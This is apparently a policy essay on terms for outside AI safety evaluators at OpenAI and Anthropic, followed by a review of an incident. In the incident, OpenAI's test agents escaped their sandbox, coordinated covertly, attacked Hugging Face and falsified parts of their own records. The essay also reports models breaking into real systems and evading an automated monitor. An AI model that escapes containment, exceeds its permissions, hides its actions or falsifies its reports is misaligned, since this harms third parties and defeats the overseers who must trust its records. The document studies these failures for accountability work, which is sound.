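Earlier ties can complicate the choice of outsider. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI to test training methods designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it will also be judging a research partner. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

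A company may also want to approve individuals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to keep out a well-known critic. Recording each refusal in the final report, as chemical weapons inspectors must, would limit that risk.

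In a joint evaluation, someone other than the developer could choose the observer. For example, a government institute could propose three candidates and let each company reject one. With two companies, at least one candidate would remain, and neither company could insist on an observer friendly to it.

### Scope

A narrow scope lets a small team finish on time and shows the company what it must prepare. It also lets the company decide which questions stay unanswered. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that Apollo's access extends only to the models, periods and questions it has agreed on with OpenAI. If Apollo found signs that a problem had begun a month before the agreed period, it would need OpenAI's consent to look further back.

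METR's scope at OpenAI is narrow in a different way, since it is limited to the selected training run. Within that run, METR can follow any lead, which suits an inquiry into unexpected behaviour because nobody can fully list such behaviour in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was still narrower than METR had proposed in October, when METR called for a broad survey of how a company's agents might misbehave.

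METR's scope at Anthropic is broader, since it can publish assessments of risk, incidents and the company's practices. As thezvi pointed out, none of OpenAI's four agreements covers the company's practices, so no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest to doing this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to run an eight-week assessment that includes how test results affect model release decisions.

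For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed each company over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, instead of tying the work to a model's release. It could therefore examine models that the companies used internally and might never release, and a company could not escape review by delaying a launch.

### Access to systems and records

A company can give an outsider access to everything except listed categories, or only to listed items. Anthropic takes the first approach with METR. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models (the design of the underlying network), and METR can see much of the rest. Clubic reported that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic still generally tries to share architectural details that matter enough, after an internal review.

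OpenAI takes the second approach. Transluce will have access to "a handful" of models, at least one of them internal, along with selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and written arguments that the models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The difference matters most for evidence that the outsider does not know exists. If a METR researcher at Anthropic comes across an unfamiliar folder, the researcher can open it by default. A Transluce researcher would have to learn of the folder and then ask for it. The second approach is safer for the company because an item it forgets to list stays private instead of being exposed.

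As a partial remedy, Transluce negotiated terms under which it will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, though it can do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. This promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable document may also contain a trade secret, and only OpenAI would know why it withheld the document.

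### Talking to staff

Documents record what people thought worth writing down, so outsiders also need to talk to staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can share information outside the excluded categories with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

At OpenAI, Apollo can talk to employees on a list approved by the company. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* added that Apollo can suggest people for the list. If an employee who is not on it approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unlisted employee with a concern would therefore have to accept that the company would know about the conversation.

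An approved list of interviewees can leave out people with important information even if the company has nothing to hide. Suppose that 300 employees work on a model and 5 of them know that a safeguard failed. A list of 20 employees picked at random would have about a 29% chance of including at least one of the 5, and a list of 100 would have about an 87% chance. The chance would be higher if the company chose the best-informed people and lower if it avoided awkward witnesses.

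OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI officially confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule is sensible in that an employee may be mistaken, out of date or speaking loosely, and a quotation in a published report could look like an admission by the company. But it also gives the company a say over testimony that an air accident investigator would record without the company's approval.

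Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days in October. If Apollo could find the system's logs, it could publish what they show without OpenAI's confirmation. If the logs fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI refused, readers would know that something was unconfirmed, but perhaps not what it was. The rule therefore works best when the outsider also has wide access to records, but Apollo's access is limited.

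In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy would protect employees from their managers' disapproval, but it would not determine whether the evaluator could publish what they said. A rule covering both issues might let staff speak privately and require the evaluator to confirm their factual claims with a record or a second witness before publishing them.

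### Who watches the outsider

One proposal in the October 2026 negotiations was to bar evaluators from serving two companies at once, so that they could not carry secrets from one to the other. METR has a team at Anthropic and is also assessing OpenAI. Few organisations can do this work, so the rule would leave both companies with less choice.

One solution is to supervise the visiting researchers physically, as OpenAI did with escorts and controlled devices in the summer pilot. Controlled devices reduce the risk of copying without revealing what the researchers think. An escort is more intrusive. Employees may speak less freely in front of someone from their own company, and the company can learn which leads the researchers are following.

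Anthropic also relies on a barrier inside METR. The six researchers have signed binding agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects secrets while leaving the researchers fairly free at Anthropic. But the team cannot ask those colleagues, who may be the best qualified, to check a surprising result.

OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and "cool off" periods. A waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor helps protect information the evaluator remembers, which a device check cannot catch. The wait also makes the job less attractive, especially to junior researchers on short contracts.

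### What the company may remove

Anthropic's rule for METR is the least restrictive in use. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. METR had already publicly judged Anthropic's redactions in its March 2026 review.

The summer pilot at OpenAI was at the other extreme, since readers could not learn from the researchers what OpenAI had removed or whether it mattered. A hidden redaction damages a report more than a visible one because readers cannot judge how much is missing, so they may suspect a company that removed nothing or trust one that removed a lot.

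OpenAI's later agreements fall in between. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Publishing a conclusion without its evidence protects secrets, but the public then has to trust the outsider. A report might say that a model disabled its monitoring in 6 of 200 attempts, or only that it "sometimes" did so. Another laboratory could compare the rate with its own test results, but it could do little with "sometimes". An evaluator could negotiate a minimum in advance, such as the right to publish totals and rates even when the transcripts stay private.

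Transluce's full report will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can approach the committee directly if that does not resolve them. The committee can see the evidence and could press managers to act on it, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so it cannot replace an outside adjudicator.

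### Who decides on publication

OpenAI's earlier contracts required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, according to excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Confidential information included the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the contract itself, so assessors needed permission to describe the restrictions on them.

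OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it listed several that it had approved, including METR's report on GPT-5. Advance review can catch a mistake, or a leak that nobody could undo. But "accuracy" can include judgements. If the assessor calls a risk moderate and the company calls it low, a company with the right to approve the text can decide which word readers see.

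Newer terms let a developer comment on an outsider's findings without giving it the power to approve them. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without the company's consent. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions, methods and limitations, including questions it could not assess. It also has "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A contract that kept its own terms secret would have prevented this.

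An outsider can have editorial control over a report and still be unable to write about the most important subject. Transluce controls its own text but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one such model, so the public will learn nothing specific about the system outsiders know least about. The restriction protects unreleased products, but it may be unnecessary once OpenAI releases or replaces the model. A delay with an end date would protect the same secret and let the public eventually see the results.

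The terms need a separate clause on when the outsider can publish. OpenAI's protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods, which give a company time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it. A limit of, say, 90 days would serve that purpose, but an open-ended delay could amount to a veto.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Control over the report |
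|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Risk from internal AI agents at four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Companies approve non-public facts, not the report; they can leave silently |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, lowest tier | One chapter of a risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Anthropic approves publication |
| METR at Anthropic, top tier | Risks, incidents and practices | Similar to risk assessment staff, with listed exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
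| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Monitoring of agents | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Public summary only; OpenAI can redact, and the researchers cannot disclose it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Attempts by models to undermine controls | Agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence; attestation for staff statements |
| METR at OpenAI, first assessment | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Saved versions of the model, test records and monitoring records | Independent publication, subject to redaction and possible delay |
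| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Own text; redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI, with some published |

### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar commitment, and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed researchers. Critics said the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge.

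Transluce, one of the four assessors, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems before anyone writes a formal document. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor, giving them very different amounts of time and access.

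Three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers also criticized the scheme, calling it a retreat from Altman's commitment, and thezvi quoted them at length. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already promised more. Thezvi added that the dismissals, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, could make the remaining staff more cautious with assessors.

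OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers used.

The lack of standards is real but does not explain the gap. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also stated, in September, that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A month later, Anthropic gave METR much broader access. Companies can offer better terms without waiting for a standard. Assessors can already describe their terms using the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions, as Transluce will do in its report.

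The promise to deepen access is easier to test. If Transluce's assessment in early 2027 covers more models and includes release decisions, and METR's second assessment goes ahead with a broader scope, the November terms will look like a first stage. OpenAI has also moved a long way from its 2025 contracts, which required its approval for every publication, though the new agreements may still fall short of the pledge. Anthropic's best terms apply to only one organisation.

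### Draft terms for a three-way test

Suppose two companies and a government institute plan to test whether a new model can help attack computer networks. Company A built the model, Company B has a good set of attack tests, and the institute will run a similar set of its own. All three are parties, because A's model is under test and B and the institute would have to explain any mistakes in their tests. They want to admit a university researcher, first as a silent observer and, in a later round, as an observer who can publish.

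| Choice | Silent observer | Publishing observer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Institute proposes; A and B can object on grounds of security or conflict of interest | Same, and the researcher's report lists any objection |
| Scope | One version of the model, tested from 1 to 12 March | Same, plus the preparation of the tests |
| Records | Whatever appears on screen during the runs | Settings, raw results and logs for every run |
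| Staff | No questions | Private interviews with anyone who prepared or ran a test |
| Attestation | None | A company confirms or declines within five working days |
| Supervision | Escort and a company laptop | Company laptop; no escort during interviews |
| Redaction | None needed, since the notes stay sealed | Listed categories only, within ten days, each one marked |
| Publication | Joint report states that an observer attended | Researcher's own report on 30 April, even if the parties have not agreed on theirs |

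The silent observer's notes go to a lawyer acceptable to all three parties. The lawyer opens them only if the parties disagree about what happened. Without a provision like this, a silent observer would do little more than make people behave more carefully while watched.

Now suppose the model completes 12 of 40 tasks in B's tests and 22 of 40 in the institute's. On 4 March, an engineer from Company A mentions in front of the researcher that a safety filter was still on during B's runs.

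The silent observer can only take notes. If A and B later argue about the gap between the scores, the lawyer can open the notes and the parties can repeat the test. If they decide the gap is unimportant, the joint report may print both numbers without explanation, and the observer has no right to correct it.

The publishing observer can ask Company A to attest that the filter was on. If A declines, the observer can check the logs for B's runs and publish what they show. Company B would probably repeat the test before the observer published, since a corrected score of 21 out of 40 would embarrass it less than an outsider's account of the mistake. The disagreement might end within days because the observer can both see the logs and publish.

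This power puts pressure on the parties. Company A might send a lawyer to every session, warn its engineers not to chat, or decline to take part. The drafts reduce this pressure by keeping the researcher out of the meetings where the parties write the joint report, and by limiting the researcher's own report to the tests and their results.

Both versions also need a rule for accidents. On 3 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July. OpenAI called for clearer rules on when to stop tests and notify developers. In the example, whoever sees the model reach a system outside the test stops the run and tells all three parties and the researcher within 24 hours. If the accident happened in the institute's test, the institute would have to explain its own conduct and could no longer choose the outsider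 for the review that followed.

Lastly, either company may withdraw at any time, but the institute will announce the withdrawal and its date within a week. Company A would then have to choose between a bad result and a public exit, which is a much harder choice than METR's silent exit offered.

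## Running an AI incident review with outsiders present

The terms in the previous section mostly apply to planned work. After an incident, outsiders have to negotiate terms while the company is still finding out what its systems did. The best-documented example is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their closed environment and communicated with one another without permission. About 1,200 agents did so, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems, according to METR. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

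### Agreeing on the questions

OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July. METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind on 28 July, reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and started work that evening with Redwood. METR listed the seven questions that the three-person team had agreed to answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
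2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate copies of the models work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair, since about 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. But the agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, so the team could examine the contribution of someone else's benchmark but not that of OpenAI's training methods. The team's answer did mention one of OpenAI's choices, launching tens of thousands of agents at once and letting some run for days.

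The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the team back twice, and the evidence grew each time.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the agents' message board | The team's view of the evidence |
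|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete |

A transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions. The agents left notes for one another on the message board. The board's 1.2 million entries amounted to only about 70,000 messages and files, because an agent had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

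OpenAI's staff had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to find the main agents responsible quickly, but it tends to miss agents whose part in the attack the company has not yet recognised. On 3 August, the team sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. It also offered to continue with the data it had if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

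During the second visit, the team found a way to measure the gaps in the transcripts. It took 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It traced only three of the 15, though with so small a sample the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

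This test probably did more than the earlier request to get the team better evidence. It produced a number that OpenAI could check, which was harder to dispute than a general complaint about missing data. After checking it, OpenAI invited the team back. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team repeated its test on 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of another six. METR concluded that the agents in its final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although some of their transcripts had small gaps.

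The additional evidence changed the findings. The team learned only during the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. It also discovered that a label it had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July, as planned, the report would have missed both facts.

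The team also interviewed nine researchers in some depth, about eight of them during the first visit. It asked what the agents had done and how OpenAI had assembled the data. METR found the researchers forthcoming, though staff may have become more careful with outsiders since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn.

### The missing model

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. The team could read what the agents had written but could not rerun the model to see what it would do in different circumstances.

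In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It suggested that the models had believed they were in a simulation, because they had written so in their reasoning. Anthropic later reran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript with different evidence about whether the targets were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

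METR's conclusions about why the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face rest mostly on what the agents wrote. Those conclusions may be right, but nobody has tested them in this way.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Working 12 hours a day for six days, the three researchers would have had about ten minutes for each transcript. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

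These analysts produced well over a thousand pages. OpenAI raised the team's model usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safety filters that had initially interfered with the analysis.

The researchers checked as much as they could by hand and caught several errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described an obviously deceptive act without making the deception clear. METR found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident it would have noticed one.

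Some findings depend less than others on the analysts. The team tested its reconstructed timeline by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and its estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Findings that something rarely happened are harder to check. For example, the analysts reported that agents seldom tried to deceive people, but an analyst that sympathises with the agents would probably miss evidence of deception.

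Suppose ten transcripts each contain a serious deception and an analyst has an even chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But when the same model reads every transcript, one blind spot could make it miss all ten. Anthropic found such a blind spot in an automated monitor it tested on its own incidents. The monitor would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

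A future team could have a model from a different developer reread a random sample of the transcripts and count the disagreements. The company would have to let a competitor's model process its records, unless the team ran a downloadable model on the company's own computers.

### Drafts and redactions

The team sent OpenAI its first draft on 1 August and longer versions on 7 and 19 August. OpenAI returned comments on each draft, along with redactions from the second draft onwards. The comments went beyond protecting secrets, and the team made some changes to structure, emphasis and tone in response. These changes are harder to evaluate than a deletion because readers cannot see the original emphasis.

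The two sides had agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work in a general way. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. For example, the report notes that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In a passage on how often the agents' working environments restarted, the team warned that it might have rounded the counts and was deliberately not explaining how.

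The report's opening summary covers cases in which the two sides could not agree on such wording. In it, METR stated that, except where the report said so, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the team mention it, the team would have had to change or drop this sentence. Readers would then have known that something was missing, but not what.

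A statement about what was removed from a report works best if an outsider words it the same way every time, so that a change stands out. METR had put an almost identical statement in its Frontier Risk Report in May. But the statement covers only information important to the team's conclusions. OpenAI could remove a fact about its response to the attack without making the statement false, since the team drew no conclusions about the response.

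The team chose the thirty passages of the agents' reasoning that OpenAI allowed it to quote. It paraphrased others in curly brackets and marked the parts it was unsure about. This was careful, but the exact words matter when judging what an agent intended. For example, one agent decided not to take part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious, and readers have only a paraphrase of its reasoning.

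Anthropic, by contrast, released the whole transcript of the most worrying of its own incidents so that other researchers could check its analysis. Companies therefore do not always have to treat a model's raw reasoning as a trade secret, although OpenAI may have had more to protect in an unreleased research model.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outsiders' report. By then OpenAI had read three drafts of the outsiders' report, but they had seen none of OpenAI's. Each report covered things the other left out, so readers had to compare the two themselves.

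The outsiders contributed most by analyzing the agents' reasoning. OpenAI described the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their test tasks. The outsiders examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about, or access to, the system that would score them, while 89 were interested in solutions or other agents' records. The first motive was the main one for about 60 agents and the second for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped, so the 60-to-30 split is uncertain.

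They also found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. Across all the transcripts, the analysts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did so. Clearer instructions would therefore do little to prevent another attack by agents that already know they are breaking the rules.

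The outsiders explained how incomplete and unreliable their evidence was, which helped readers judge the findings. Their requests may also have improved OpenAI's inquiry. OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts after the team measured the gaps in the earlier one.

### What the scope kept from view

OpenAI said it started the period in scope on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal software store that the agents later used for messages. It ended the period on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The outsiders could not check whether 26 June was the first time. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from the days that followed it.

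OpenAI's report covers a longer period. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to a test that used the same benchmark, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, other staff found that agents had taken control of the software store, so OpenAI took it offline and changed its settings. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to the attack began the next day.

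OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of these early signals. An accident board would closely examine the decisions to let the test continue and then to resume testing. The outsiders had no mandate to ask who made them or what those people knew, so OpenAI's account is the only one available.

The end date also affected evidence from within the agreed period. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to the system that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The outsiders thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from that last week.

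### Hugging Face's part

Hugging Face, the injured party, had begun its own inquiry and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The outsiders used Hugging Face's published timeline for some of the technical details and for the date on which it shut the agents out. Hugging Face otherwise had almost no part in the review. The outsiders made their agreement with OpenAI, exchanged drafts only with OpenAI, and described interviews only with its researchers. The review's scope also excluded the extent of the security breach, which is probably what Hugging Face and its users most wanted to know.

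Hugging Face could have improved the evidence with its server logs, which were a separate record of the same events. The agents had falsified some of their own records, and many of the transcripts had gaps. The team could have drawn 100 actions at random from the logs and looked for them in the transcripts, as it did with the messages.

An injured company may be considering a lawsuit and could use the review to collect evidence. A review could still accept the company's logs, let its engineers correct factual errors in the relevant part of the draft, and keep its lawyers out. Hugging Face could have objected publicly if the review had ignored a correction.

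### METR's proposal

METR's proposal of 28 July was much more ambitious than the inquiry that began the next day. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them thoroughly.

It contained two groups of questions. Most of the seven questions come from the first group, which was about what happened and how far the agents were willing to go. The second was about causes. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

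The table compares the proposal with the OpenAI inquiry and with the one that METR later agreed with Anthropic.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with possible extension |
| Transcripts | Complete records | About 1,300, almost all from the week of the attack | Includes transcripts from outside the incident dates |
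| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Use of the models | All the models involved | Main model unavailable | "Wide-ranging access"; no details on running models |
| Causes in training | Central question | Out of scope | Anthropic has studied them; METR's questions not announced |

METR acknowledged in the proposal that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts more quickly. The OpenAI inquiry fits that description, and its report came out less than six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. A deeper inquiry into causes would have been the natural next step. METR's later assessment of one large OpenAI training run covers part of that subject, but it is not an investigation of this attack.

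According to METR's summary, the proposal also covered how investigators should share their findings. In the OpenAI inquiry, the company kept most of the control over this. The outsiders published under their own names, but OpenAI could remove any non-public fact. Anthropic's later terms for embedded evaluators instead limit redactions to categories defined beforehand.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

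Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Both companies were parties, since the incidents happened because a faulty setup left the models connected to the internet when the instructions said they were not. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it also planned an independent review with METR. The two organizations had signed an agreement by the time Anthropic published its own longer assessment in September.

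METR's involvement exposed a gap in Anthropic's first search before METR's own investigation started. That search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It might have discovered the fourth incident anyway, but preparing evidence for an outsider made it check whether its first search had been complete.

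The work should also be easier to do by hand. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each by a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours, so a small team could read every transcript. After the OpenAI inquiry, METR wrote that it was less confident that it understood that attack than it would be with simpler incidents that people could investigate manually.

Anthropic published its explanation before METR had finished its own, which gives METR specific claims to test. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It could not identify a single cause in training. Because Anthropic published first, readers will already know its explanation when METR's appears, and a correction may attract less attention.

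METR had not published a report on these incidents by 5 November. That is not yet a concern, because eight weeks from a September agreement would have ended between late October and late November, and the agreement allows an extension. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but any extension needs both sides' consent. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement what it could remove from METR's report.

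### Whether the inquiry was independent

The OpenAI inquiry lacked the independence of an air accident investigation. OpenAI set the dates, had a say in the questions, selected the first transcripts, supplied the model that analysed them and could redact the report. It also decided whether the team could return, and METR admitted that concern about future invitations influenced some of its drafting decisions.

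METR nevertheless called the inquiry "an excellent precedent". It argued that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and credited OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and making staff available at an unusually busy time. OpenAI had no legal duty to do this. It also invited the team back after each of the first two drafts described gaps in the evidence, when it could have published the report with those gaps.

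Both views are reasonable because they concern different parts of the work. The team seems to have reached its own answers, some of them unflattering to OpenAI, and it was frank about their weaknesses. But it had little control over which questions it could ask. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but no reassurance about the company's conduct before or after.

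METR could have refused these terms, but the public would then have had only OpenAI's account. Threatening to refuse might have won METR a wider scope, because OpenAI had already announced that it would work with METR and would have had to explain a withdrawal. An outsider has the most bargaining power between such an announcement and the first visit, which in this case were days apart.

The inquiry's value as a precedent depends on which of its terms other companies copy. A company could cite it to justify a two-day visit and a right to remove any non-public fact. But the first inquiry to follow it started from better terms, because Anthropic agreed to eight weeks and to records from outside the incident dates.

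### An order of steps

A company and the outsiders in its review could follow the steps below. The signs of failure come mostly from the OpenAI inquiry, and several appeared even though both sides were cooperating.

| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the records | Copy logs to a system that neither the agents nor the staff under review can change | The only copy dates from after the agents gained control of the system |
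| 2. Identify the parties | List every organisation that caused, suffered or contributed to the incident, and ask the injured ones for evidence | The injured company learns the findings when the public does |
| 3. Agree on questions and dates | Include what staff knew and how they responded, and let the outsiders extend the dates if the evidence leads further back | Causes outside the company are in scope and causes inside it are not |
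| 4. Agree on publication | Define what the company may remove, and set a date for the report | The outsiders cannot describe their own terms |
| 5. Hand over the evidence | Select records by a simple rule that the outsiders can repeat | Staff chose the records, and nobody knows what share they represent |
| 6. Test for gaps | Pick events at random and look for them in the records | The outsiders can trace only a minority of the events |
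| 7. Question staff | Include the people who handled early warnings | Everyone interviewed works on the company's own inquiry |
| 8. Analyse and experiment | Rerun the models under changed conditions, and check AI analysts with a different model | The conclusions about motives rest only on what the agents wrote |
| 9. Circulate the draft | Send the relevant parts to all parties, and keep a list of the changes they request | Comments alter the emphasis without adding any evidence |
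| 10. Publish | Let the outsiders read the company's report a few days beforehand | Two accounts appear on the same day, and nobody has compared them |

A company should preserve the records first, because no later agreement can restore a deleted log. It should do this as soon as it suspects an incident, before it knows whether it will invite outsiders.

Steps 5 to 9 are likely to repeat. The OpenAI inquiry went through them three times in 28 days, and more than three quarters of that time went to drafting, comments and requests for data away from the company's offices. A plan that allows time only for the visits will run late or leave out the test for gaps. The two sides could agree on a threshold in advance, for example that the outsiders will not draft conclusions until they can trace at least 90 of 100 random events. The company would then know how much evidence it had to produce, and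 the outsiders would not have to ask for another invitation.

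## Which disagreements in AI reviews were settled and which escalated

In the Hugging Face inquiry, the argument over missing transcripts ended when OpenAI provided a fuller set. Few disagreements in AI reviews have ended so cleanly. In published reports, Anthropic and its reviewers have corrected some points and left others open. OpenAI's dispute with three of its own researchers went straight to the press.

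### A miscounted survey answer

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and development, and that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

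Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met this threshold. METR asked for details and reported in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that five of them had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had either judged an easier or different threshold or changed their minds on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up.

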